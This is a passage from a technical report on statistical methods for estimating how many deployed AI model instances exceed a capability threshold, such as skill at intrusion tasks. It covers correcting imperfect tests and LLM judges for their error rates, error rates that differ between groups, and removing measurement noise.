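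Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ordering of the three methods that use the test holds in general. They used the efficient influence function, which identifies the lowest variance an estimator can reach in large samples. For a yes-or-no test with a random validation set, PPI++ and maximum likelihood both reach this minimum. PPI's variance is larger, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still, unless the test is perfect.

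They then ran simulations with 2,000 items, true shares from 10% to 90%, and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

The team also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two language models judged the same comparisons, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the validation set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ and its equivalents were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI. The Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points, too wide to be useful for comparing models.

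However, the comparison leaves out direct estimation. Each validation set had only 40 to 50 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or no precision, which is plausible given that their J was only 0.14 to 0.46. In theory, PPI++ is never less precise than direct estimation, but the theory applies to large samples, and estimating λ from a few dozen labels loses some precision. According to the conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the calibration-based approach is often, but not always, more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates.

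An evaluator can do better than PPI++ by using the test results to decide which instances to assess. Conditional calibration allows this because it needs a random sample of the positives and a random sample of the negatives, in any proportion. In the running example, a random 250 instances would include only 20 positives. Assessing 80 positives and 170 negatives instead would lower the standard error from 1.0 points to about 0.8, as precise as direct estimation from roughly 600 random assessments. The 0.8 figure is approximate because only one or two of the 170 negatives would be above the threshold, and the estimate depends heavily on how many the sample happens to include.

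### When the correction beats direct estimation

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected share is more precise than one based on human labels alone. They assume a random validation set, an unlimited number of test results, and a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both q. With many labels, the correction has the lower variance when

π(1 − π) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The left side is the variance that each assessment contributes to direct estimation. It becomes very small when the capability is rare, because nearly every sampled instance is below the threshold and the count varies little. The right side is the variance that each assessment contributes to the correction. It doesn't depend on the true share, because the evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate however rare the capability is.

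| True share | Sensitivity and specificity needed to beat direct estimation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% |
| 4% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 89.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% |

A test with sensitivity and specificity both below 85.4% does not outperform direct estimation at any true share. As a rule of thumb, when a capability is rare, the test's error rate must be lower than the share it measures.

The running example's test has unequal error rates, so the right side becomes [π·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)] / J². This is 0.092, more than twice the left side of 0.038. If the specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the right side would fall to 0.025 and the correction would be more precise than direct estimation, with a standard error of 1.0 points against 1.2. PPI++ would still be more precise than either, at 0.8 points. Improving the sensitivity would help the correction much less than improving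 the specificity.

When the validation set is a fresh random sample, Rogan–Gladen may not be the best choice even if the test is accurate. The case for it is stronger when the evaluator can build a validation set once and reuse it for many surveys. Suppose a laboratory measures the test's error rates on 2,000 instances below the threshold and 200 above it. With a very large survey, the corrected share then has a standard error of 0.64 percentage points. To match that, direct estimation would need about 930 new reference assessments for each survey. Over a year of monthly surveys, it would need about 11,000 assessments, compared with 2,200 for the reusable validation set.

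The saving depends on the error rates staying the same from month to month, an assumption that Fiedler tested for judges shared between models. Reuse also means that the monthly errors are not independent. If the laboratory has overestimated the specificity, every monthly figure will be too high, and averaging them won't remove the error.

### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

When there are few reference assessments, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage with *constrained maximum likelihood*. A computer searches for the true share, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed counts most probable, but it may only consider error rates within set bounds. It maximises

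n₁₁ log(π·Se) + n₁₀ log(π(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − π)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − π)Sp) + k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)

The first four terms describe the assessed instances. In n₁₀, for example, the 1 means that the instance is above the threshold and the 0 means that it tested negative. The last two terms describe the survey, in which k of n instances test positive. Here p is the apparent share implied by the candidate values. Because π also appears in the first four terms, the method assumes that the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity are the same in the validation set and the population.

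Shen's team derives the bounds from the assessments. For each error rate, they start with every value equally likely, update on the data, and take the middle 75% of the resulting probability distribution. In the sample of 250 above, this gives a sensitivity from about 57% to 87% and a false-positive rate from 2.7% to 5.6%. The unconstrained search finds 82% and 4.7%, both within these ranges, so the bounds change nothing here. They matter only when a small validation set would otherwise lead to implausible error rates.

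If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data under the same bounds doesn't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. In that case, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a small mistake in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate 24 times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity when the true share is 4%. An evaluator who sets bounds from outside knowledge should therefore take the most care with the bound on false positives.

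On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as adding 10% more reference assessments would. Splitting the data by the judge's confidence and fitting each part separately gave reductions of up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

### Testing whether the share is below a limit

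Sometimes an evaluator needs only to know whether the share is below a limit, for example before a provider expands access. The serious mistake is then false assurance, or declaring the share below the limit when it isn't. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this purpose. The paper applies it to a language model's failure rate, but it works the same way for a share of instances.

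With a limit of 10% and the running example's original survey and validation set, the steps are:

1. Convert the limit into an apparent share. If 10% of instances were above the threshold, 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 12.5% would test positive.
2. Calculate the uncertainty at that point, including the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. The standard error is 1.8 points.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors, which allows a 5% risk of false assurance. The cut-off is 9.5%.
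4. Declare the share to be below the limit if the survey's apparent share is lower than the cut-off. In the running example it is 8%, so the population passes.

Treating the error rates as exact would have put the cut-off at 10.8% and raised the risk of false assurance well above 5%. The procedure is stricter when the validation set is small, so an evaluator can't make a population pass by doing less validation.

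However, the control is approximate. The theorem allows a risk of 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of each sample size, although the paper describes this as a finite-sample guarantee. With ten or so instances known to be above the threshold, that term may not be small. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures and very small validation sets, and suggest exact binomial methods for those cases. They also warn against choosing a judge on the same data used to measure its error rates. An evaluator would make the same mistake by trying several cut-offs for a capability test and keeping the one that looks best on the validation set.

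A procedure that limits the risk of false assurance can still fail a safe population. If the true share is 4%, the procedure above will pass the population about 80% of the time. Direct testing, with 250 random reference assessments and the same 5% risk of false assurance, will pass it about 97% of the time. If the test's specificity were 0.99, the procedure above would pass the population about 99% of the time and would be the better choice if the evaluator could easily obtain the 50 capable instances for the validation set.

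Feng and colleagues give a general condition for when their procedure beats direct testing with a random validation set. When the true share is close to the limit, this condition is the same as the one for the corrected share to beat direct estimation. The further the share is below the limit, the more accurate the test has to be. In their experiments, the procedure did best with accurate judges, but tests based on PPI usually detected a safe model more often. Neither matched a version of the procedure that used the judge's true error rates. Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power in exchange for explicit error rates, which show whether a judge fails by missing cases or by raising false alarms.

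## Error rates that differ between groups of instances

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the test has the same error rates in the population as in the validation set. Edwards and colleagues call such error rates transportable, and suggest that a lack of suitable ones may be the largest barrier to using the correction.

The condition can fail because of *differential misclassification*, in which a test's error rates differ between groups of instances with the same true status. For example, a test might wrongly flag 2% of incapable instances that answer customers' questions and 10% of incapable instances that write software. If the validation set contains mostly question-answering instances, the specificity estimated from it will be too high for a population that mostly writes software.

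### The cost of a small mistake

Suppose the specificity in the running example is 0.93 in the population, but the evaluator assumes the 0.95 measured in validation. With a true share of 4%, 9.9% of instances test positive, and the correction gives (0.0992 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 6.6%. The 2-point error in specificity raises the estimate by 2.6 points.

Fiedler derives the general formula for a case where an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one language model and uses them for another. In this report's notation, the error in the corrected share is

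[π·(Se − Se′) − (1 − π)·(Sp − Sp′)] / J′

Here Se and Sp are the population's actual rates, Se′ and Sp′ are the assumed ones, and J′ is Se′ + Sp′ − 1. For the running example, with an assumed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95:

| Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Corrected share (truth: 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 6.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
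| 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.9% |

Even a 20-point mistake in sensitivity does less damage here than a 2-point mistake in specificity.

The confidence interval doesn't allow for either mistake, because it covers only chance variation in the validation results.

### Why adapted instances may differ

The same automated judge can be much less reliable in one domain than in another. Ravikumar's judge, which checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue, misjudged 2.3% of films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. A grader of capability tests could likewise be more accurate on one customer's kind of work than on another's.

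Language can cause similar differences. An instance that a customer has adapted to work in Thai may do badly on instructions written in English, and the grader may misread its answers. A standard test harness is also more likely to miss the capability of an instance that depends on a customer's own software. Refusal habits can also cause differences, because fine-tuning can weaken them in some groups and not in others.

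Memory can affect both the false positive and false negative rates, because an instance with a long history has had more time to collect leaked answers and outdated notes. Error rates measured on new instances may be wrong for instances that have been in use for a year. Error rates can also change as instances near the threshold become more common.

Validation instances built in a laboratory may differ from deployed ones in several of these ways at once. Capable instances are rare, so an evaluator might make some by fine-tuning copies on intrusion tasks or giving them hacking skills. These copies would run in the evaluator's own harness and might seldom refuse, so the test would probably detect a larger share of them than of capable instances in the field. The known-below instances might be fresh copies with empty memories, which cannot pass by remembering an old answer. The measured sensitivity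 and specificity would then both be too high. For a rare capability, the inflated specificity would usually have the larger effect, making the corrected share too high.

The same test can have different measured error rates depending on which cases are used to validate it. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists and used an automatic scorer to detect unsupported claims in their answers. The scorer caught 66% of the claims that a reference rater found in a sample that deliberately included many difficult answers, and 97% in a sample balanced across models and prompts. The reference rater was another language model, so neither figure measures the scorer's true sensitivity.

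### One share from two groups

Suppose two equally large groups make up the population:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Apparent share | 3.8% | 15.0% |

Overall, 6% of instances are above the threshold and 9.4% test positive. The evaluator builds a validation set with equal numbers of capable instances from groups A and B, and equal numbers of incapable ones. The pooled sensitivity is then 0.75 and the pooled specificity is 0.94, so the corrected share is 4.9%, below the true 6%.

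The pooled sensitivity is wrong because capable instances aren't evenly split between the groups. Five out of six are in group B, where the test misses more of them, so the sensitivity for the whole population is 0.65. The result depends heavily on where the validation instances come from:

| Validation set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share (truth: 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the population | 0.65 | 0.942 | 6.0% |
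| Equal numbers from each group | 0.75 | 0.940 | 4.9% |
| Group A only | 0.90 | 0.980 | 8.4% |
| Group B only | 0.60 | 0.900 | −1.2% |

The top row shows that differential misclassification doesn't always bias an overall estimate. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, using simulated data with five patterns of misclassification. Estimates that used pooled error rates had little bias when the validation set had the same mix of characteristics as the target population, as a simple random sample would, but were biased when the mix differed.

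*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an exact formula for the mistake in the sensitivity when an evaluator applies a judge's error rates to a different agent:

Se − Se′ = Cov(w, s)

Here s is the judge's sensitivity for a particular kind of run, and w is that kind's share of the new agent's successes divided by its share of the successes in the validation data. The covariance is taken over the validation successes. The formula assumes that the judge treats runs of the same kind and true status alike, whichever agent produced them. In the two-group example, with equal numbers from each group, w is 1/3 for group A and 5/3 for group B, and the covariance is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. If the judge had the same sensitivity in both groups, the covariance would be zero and the different mix would introduce no error.

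Differences in error rates between groups can distort the corrected estimate most when the validation set is purpose-built, which is also when the Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful. A random validation set avoids this problem.

### Correcting within each group

In the supplement to their paper on the estimator, Edwards and colleagues give a procedure for a validation set whose mix differs from the population's:

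1. Measure sensitivity and specificity separately in each group.
2. Correct each group's apparent share with that group's own rates.
3. Average the corrected shares, weighting each group by its size in the population.

In the example, this gives (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 2% for group A and (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 10% for group B. The average of the two is 6%, which is the true share.

The evaluator has to know which group each instance belongs to, in both the survey and the validation set. The groups also have to capture the differences that affect the error rates. Correcting by language won't help if the error rates depend on memory instead. When the validation data come from an earlier study, characteristics that affect the error rates may be distributed differently in the two samples. *Leveraging External Validation Data* (Ross, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes how to adjust for this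 by either standardising by those characteristics or modelling the outcome iteratively.

The main drawback of correcting each group separately is that it requires more reference assessments. Suppose an evaluator divides the running example's 1,000 surveyed instances and 250 validation instances equally among five groups. Each group then has 200 surveyed instances and 50 validation instances, of which 40 are known to be below the threshold and 10 above it. If the true share is 4% everywhere, each group's corrected share has a standard error of about 5.1 percentage points. By the usual approximation, the average over the five groups still has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the overall estimate loses little precision in this case. But with only 10 capable validation instances per group, the approximation may understate the standard error. In the simulations by Edwards and colleagues,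 correcting within groups had little bias but varied more when some groups had few validation cases. To reduce each group's standard error to 2.3 points, the evaluator would need five times as many instances of every kind.

Crayton's study shows how little a small validation sample can establish. The scorer's overall F1 score was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts in the balanced sample, which had 48 answers per prompt. Even so, a statistical test couldn't reject the possibility that all six rates were equal (p = 0.11). Crayton also used separate error rates to correct the difference between a neutral follow-up prompt and one that confidently insisted the invented thing existed. The difference was 11.3 percentage points based on the scorer's labels and 7.0 based on the reference rater's. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval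 from −14.6 to +19.7.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one rate for everyone and a separate rate for each group. It moves each group's measured rate toward the average, and moves it further when the group has less data. A simple version for specificity is

adjusted rate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / [τ² + Sp(1 − Sp)/m0]

where τ is the standard deviation of the true specificities across groups and m0 is the number of known-below instances in the group. Suppose 4 of a group's 40 known-below instances test positive, the average specificity is 0.95 and τ is 0.02. The group's own specificity is 0.90, but w is only 0.25, so the adjusted value is about 0.94. If 8% of the group's surveyed instances test positive and the sensitivity is 0.80, its corrected share is 2.4%, compared with −2.9% using its own rate. With 400 known-below instances, w would be 0.77 and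 the group's own data would dominate.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses partial pooling for a judge that gives numerical scores under several rubrics. Five human-labelled answers are too few to estimate how closely the judge's scores follow human ones on a single rubric, so the model treats each rubric's parameters as draws from a common distribution. If the slope between judge and human scores is probably below about 0.3, the paper advises investigating the judge's prompt, because no later correction will help.

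Partial pooling works badly for a group that really is unusual, because it pulls that group's rates toward an average that doesn't apply. The amount of pooling also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few groups, as the hierarchical reanalysis of the Santa Clara survey showed.

### Comparing two models with shared error rates

Pooled error rates can be correct for a population even when they are wrong for every group in it. In the two-group example, the rates from the random validation set give the correct overall share of 6%. Applying those rates to each group gives −3.5% for group A and 15.5% for group B, an estimated difference of 19 points when the true difference is 8. The negative share is at least a warning that the pooled rates don't fit.

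Fiedler studies this kind of comparison for language models graded by an automated judge. Reusing one model's validation data for another halves the human labelling.

In the simulations, one model was 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity for each model. One set of simulations kept the difference in J between the models at 0.05 and varied J itself. As J fell, the bias from using shared error rates for both models grew, and even at moderate values of J the corrected intervals contained the true difference too rarely. The other set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw comparison. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided much of the bias but were imprecise. PPI++, with labels for each model, stayed close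 to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions whose answers are known. A random third of the questions served as validation data. The shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both models, as if Qwen were an existing model with labels and Gemma a new one without them. On biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimated differences, with 95% intervals:

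| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

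The raw comparison favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the mistake larger because, with shared rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. For Mistral Large, dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by a J of 0.38 gives about −33. As long as J is positive, dividing by it cannot reverse a wrong sign. If the raw interval excludes zero, the corrected one usually will too, which makes the wrong answer look well supported.

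The judges were worse at recognising Gemma's correct reasoning. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses and 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both (0.40 and 0.35). By the formula above, the mismatch alone would lower Gemma's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The shared correction gave an estimate of 24.4%, compared with a true accuracy of 76.6%.

PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. One possible reason is that PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is weak, and those 239 questions may have favoured Gemma by chance.

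Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J, with an interval for each. These checks would have given a clear warning on biology but not on mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate (Gemma led by 0.3 points) and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

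The difference in J can also hide differences in the error rates. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma (0.64) than for Qwen (0.80), but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. These differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead of Qwen, when its real lead was 1.2.

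An evaluator of a rare capability should therefore compare the groups' specificities directly. A group with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.93 has the same J as the running example, 0.75. But if the evaluator corrects that group's results with the running example's rates, a true share of 4% comes out as 6.7%.

### Shared error rates in published studies

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) estimated how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian views. For one part of the benchmark, a panel of automated judges assessed the models' written responses to survey statements. On 200 annotated responses, the panel correctly flagged 38% of the authoritarian ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers used the same two rates to correct the results for all 17 models, and their intervals allow for the small number of annotations.

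The annotated set contained extra responses that the judges had flagged, so the researchers reweighted the rates to match the full set of responses. Reweighting helps protect an average across all the models, but not the figure for any one model. If J is 0.35 and one model's responses trigger false positives 6% of the time instead of 3%, a true share of 20% would be reported as about 27%. Eleven of the 17 estimates lie between 15% and 31%, so a shift of this size could change their order considerably.

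*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that criticisms from two different AI peer reviewers match 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The paper corrects both figures using error rates from 164 labelled pairs of criticisms, of which 85 were AI–AI, 79 were AI–human and none were human–human. It calls applying these error rates to human–human pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

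The human figure depends heavily on that assumption. The judge matched 6.0% of human–human pairs before correction, so if its false-positive rate for these pairs were 6% instead of 3.2%, the corrected figure would be zero.

The false-positive rate for human–human pairs may be lower. Pairs that concern the same part of a paper are probably the easiest to mistake for a match. They made up 29% of the labelled pairs that did not match, but only about 9% of the human–human pairs that the judge classified as not matching. If all three of the judge's false positives in validation were same-part pairs, the false-positive rate for human–human pairs would be about 1%, and the corrected figure would be nearly 6%. AI reviewers would still agree with each other about 3.6 times as often as humans do, instead of six times.

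### Comparing customers or dates

An evaluator who uses one set of error rates to compare two customers' instances, or the same population at two dates, takes the same risk as in Fiedler's biology case. Suppose the true share stays at 4% all year, but instances accumulate leaked answers and the specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. If the evaluator still corrects with 0.95, the corrected share will rise from 4% to 6.6%. With 1,000 instances in each survey, the rise in the raw share is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be mistaken for noise. With 10,000 in each, it is almost five standard errors, and the evaluator would confidently report a false increase.

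A change in the mix of instances can distort the estimated trend even if every group's error rates stay the same. In the two-group example, suppose group B grows from half of the population to 70%. The true share rises from 6% to 7.6%, but correcting with last year's pooled error rates gives an estimate of 9.8%. Correcting each group separately would avoid this mistake if the evaluator knows the new group sizes.

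Checking that the specificity hasn't changed requires a large sample. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20–30%, takes about 292 reference-negative cases per condition. By the same kind of calculation, an evaluator would need about 2,200 instances known to be below the threshold at each date for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93. Directly assessing about 550 randomly chosen instances at each date would give the same chance of detecting a doubling of the true share from 4% to 8%, without any assumption about the capability test's error rates.

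Crayton also recommends checking the comparison itself on matched cases. The reference rater labelled answers from the same 300 model-question pairs under different prompts. The scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims under a prompt that only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than under the neutral prompt, but the reference rater found only 2.3 points more. To compare two dates, an evaluator could draw a random sample of instances at the first date and give them reference assessments at both. This would measure the change among instances in use at both dates, but the evaluator would have to sample new instances separately.

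## Capability as a matter of degree

Error rates can change even when the test, the harness and the mix of customers stay the same, because a capability threshold divides a continuous scale. With a 60% threshold, instances that solve 59% and 61% of the intrusion tasks fall on opposite sides, although they are nearly identical. The scale can be wide on benchmarks with an open-ended score. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models ran a simulated trading business, and their average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, with other models at many levels in between.

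### Instances near the threshold

A test is most likely to misclassify the instances closest to its cut-off. On the earlier 20-task test with a 60% cut-off, an instance that solves 30% of such tasks in the long run tests positive about 0.5% of the time. The rate rises to 25% for an instance that solves half of them, 89% for one that solves 70%, and 99% for one that solves 80%.

Sensitivity is the average of these probabilities over all instances above the threshold, so it depends on how many of them are only just above it. Likewise, specificity depends on how many of the instances below the threshold are only just below it.

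The same pattern appears in tests of people. *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories* (Lee, Hanson and Brennan, 2000) examines job-skills tests that sort examinees into levels. The chance that two versions of a test would put the same person in different levels peaked at each cut-off and fell with distance from it. Very close to a cut-off, a test could be more likely to place someone in the wrong level than the right one. On one version, examinees belonged in the fourth level if their true score was at least 87%, but the test placed them there if they answered at least 27 of 32 questions correctly, or 84%. Someone with a true score of 84% therefore belonged in the third level but was more likely to be placed in the fourth.

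Brenner and Gefeller showed in *Statistics in Medicine* in 1997 that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence when the disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous trait, although epidemiologists often treat both as fixed. Flegal, Keyl and Nieto had described a related effect in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1991. If researchers measure a continuous exposure, such as body weight, equally well in people with and without a disease, and then sort everyone into "high" and "low" categories, the error rates can still differ between people with the disease and people without it, because one group may have more people close to the dividing line. Likewise, a test that measures two customers' instances equally well can have different error rates for each customer.

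### A fleet that learns

Suppose a provider's instances fall into four bands, and the probability of testing positive in each band never changes. Over a year, some instances improve:

| Band | Probability of testing positive | Share at the start | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | 0.01 | 90% | 80% |
| Just below | 0.30 | 6% | 14% |
| Just above | 0.70 | 3% | 5% |
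| Clearly above | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |

At the start, 4% of instances are above the threshold. The sensitivity is (0.03 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.04 = 0.773, and the same calculation for the lower bands gives a specificity of 0.972. The apparent share is 5.8%, which the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects to exactly 4%.

A year later the true share is 6% and the apparent share is 9.5%. The specificity has fallen to 0.947 because more of the instances below the threshold are now close to it, while the sensitivity has hardly changed, at 0.748. If the evaluator still uses last year's error rates, the corrected share is 9.0%, so a rise of 2 percentage points looks like a rise of 5. With 1,000 instances in each survey, the increase in the apparent share is about three standard errors, so the evaluator would have no reason to suspect that it was due to chance.

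The extra 3 points come from how the formula counts instances below the threshold. An instance that tests positive with probability q adds (q − 0.028) / 0.744 to the estimated number of capable instances, where 0.028 is the old false-positive rate and 0.744 is the old J. An instance should add 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, but one just below adds 0.37 and one clearly below subtracts 0.02. These errors cancel in the original mix, but not once instances move from one of the two lower bands to the other.

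The estimate can therefore rise even when no instance crosses the threshold. If 8% of the fleet moved from clearly below to just below, the corrected share would go up by 3.1 points with no change in the true share. The estimate can also understate real crossings. If 2% of the fleet moved from just below to just above, the corrected share would go up by only 1.1 points.

The surest remedy is to remeasure the error rates on a fresh random sample at each date. An easier precaution is to keep every instance's score, not only its positive or negative result. A growing number of scores slightly under the cut-off is a sign that last year's specificity is out of date. That number may also be worth knowing because those instances could be the next to cross the cut-off.

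### Noise alone inflates a rare share

Scores also make it possible to see how random error distorts a share. Suppose capability across the fleet follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 65. Then 6.7% of instances are above it. Now suppose the test is right on average, but each result has random noise that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. These are the shares that would score above various thresholds:

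| Threshold | No noise | Noise with SD 5 | Noise with SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65 | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.36% | 1.7% |

Noise pushes some instances' scores above the threshold and others' below it. Many more instances are slightly below 65 than slightly above it, so more are wrongly counted above the threshold than below it. The distortion gets worse as the capability gets rarer. With the larger noise, the measured share is twice the true share above 65 and more than twelve times the true share above 80.

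In general, the share scoring above a threshold c is

1 − Φ[(c − μ) / √(σ_b² + σ_w²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the mean, σ_b² is the variance of true capability between instances, and σ_w² is the variance of repeated scores within one instance.

Nutrition researchers face this problem when they estimate how many people usually eat too little or too much of something, because they often have only one or two days of data per person. *Modelling of Usual Nutrient Intakes* describes a survey with two days of recalled meals from each of 750 young Dutch adults. The two-day averages were more widely spread than people's usual intakes, so they overstated how many people had truly low or truly high intakes. *A simplified approach to estimating the distribution of occasionally-consumed dietary components* gives an example in which noise makes the standard deviation of a normal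 distribution 1.5 times as large. The level that 10% of people exceed then appears to be 1.92 true standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.28.

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this inflation if the evaluator measures the error rates on a random sample of the same fleet. With noise of SD 10, the sensitivity is 0.66 and the specificity is 0.89, and the correction turns 14.4% back into 6.7%. But if every instance then improves by 5 points, the true share rises to 15.9% and the apparent share to 24.0%. Correcting with the old error rates gives 24.1%, which is no better than the raw figure.

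### Removing the noise from the distribution

Nutrition researchers deal with the problem by estimating how much a person's intake varies from day to day and removing that variation from the distribution. An evaluator could do the same for capability scores. With the numbers above, the steps are:

1. Test every sampled instance once, and test a random subset of them a second time. The mean score is 50 and the variance of the single scores is 200.
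2. For each instance tested twice, square the difference between its two scores. Half the average of these squares estimates the within-instance variance, which here is 100.
3. Subtract this from the total variance. The remaining 100 is the variance between instances.
4. Calculate the share above 65 in a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. The result is 6.7%.

The subtraction relies on the law of total variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this law to split the variance of a benchmark score into variance due to the questions and variance due to randomness in the model's answers.

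The method requires no reference assessments, and its estimate adjusts as the fleet learns. After the 5-point improvement, the mean is 55 and the variances are unchanged, so the calculation gives the correct share of 15.9%.

The method can also be fairly precise. With 1,000 instances tested once and 100 of them tested again, the standard error of the 6.7% estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. Direct estimation from 250 reference assessments would give 1.6 points. But much of the method's precision comes from assuming that the noise averages out to zero and that capability has a particular distribution.

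*Illustration of the Importance of Adjustment for within- and between-Person Variability* (Nel, Steyn and Senekal, 2022) applied a full version of the method to 1,326 South African children aged one to nine. A caregiver reported what each child had eaten the day before, and about 11% of the children had two further reports. Because intakes were skewed, the researchers first transformed them to be roughly normal. They then fitted a model with one random term for the child and another for the day. Leaving out the day-to-day term, they simulated 100 usual intakes per child, converted these back to the original units and counted how many fell beyond each cut-off.

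For almost every nutrient, a child's intake varied more from day to day than usual intakes varied between children. Among children aged three to five, the single-day figures overstated the share with too little vitamin C by 30 percentage points and the share with too little vitamin A by 24. They understated the share with too little calcium by 7.5 points. Noise causes this kind of understatement when most of a population is already beyond the cut-off.

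For practical reasons, the repeat reports came from the last few areas the fieldworkers visited. The subset resembled the full sample on most characteristics, but an evaluator should randomly choose which instances to retest. If they retested only lightly used instances, whose results may vary less, the method would remove too little noise and leave the estimated share too high.

Testing each instance twice is enough if the subset is large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that two or three runs on half the problems in a coding benchmark were enough to estimate the intraclass correlation to within about 0.1 on average. Mustahsan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, but they had few questions to average over.

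For a fixed number of runs, testing more instances is usually better than testing the same ones more often. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with typical variances, 100 tasks run four times each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks run 40 times each. The same arithmetic applies to the average capability of a fleet. Estimating the share of instances above a threshold also requires some repeat runs, because single runs can't separate differences between instances from test error.

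### The version from educational testing

Educational testers have a similar method for tests whose answers are marked right or wrong. They define a person's *true score* as the average score that person would get over endless equivalent tests. *True-Score Theory* (Lord, 1964) examines a model in which the number of correct answers varies around the true score like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. In this model, true scores follow a four-parameter beta distribution, a flexible curve with a lower limit, an upper limit and two parameters for its shape.

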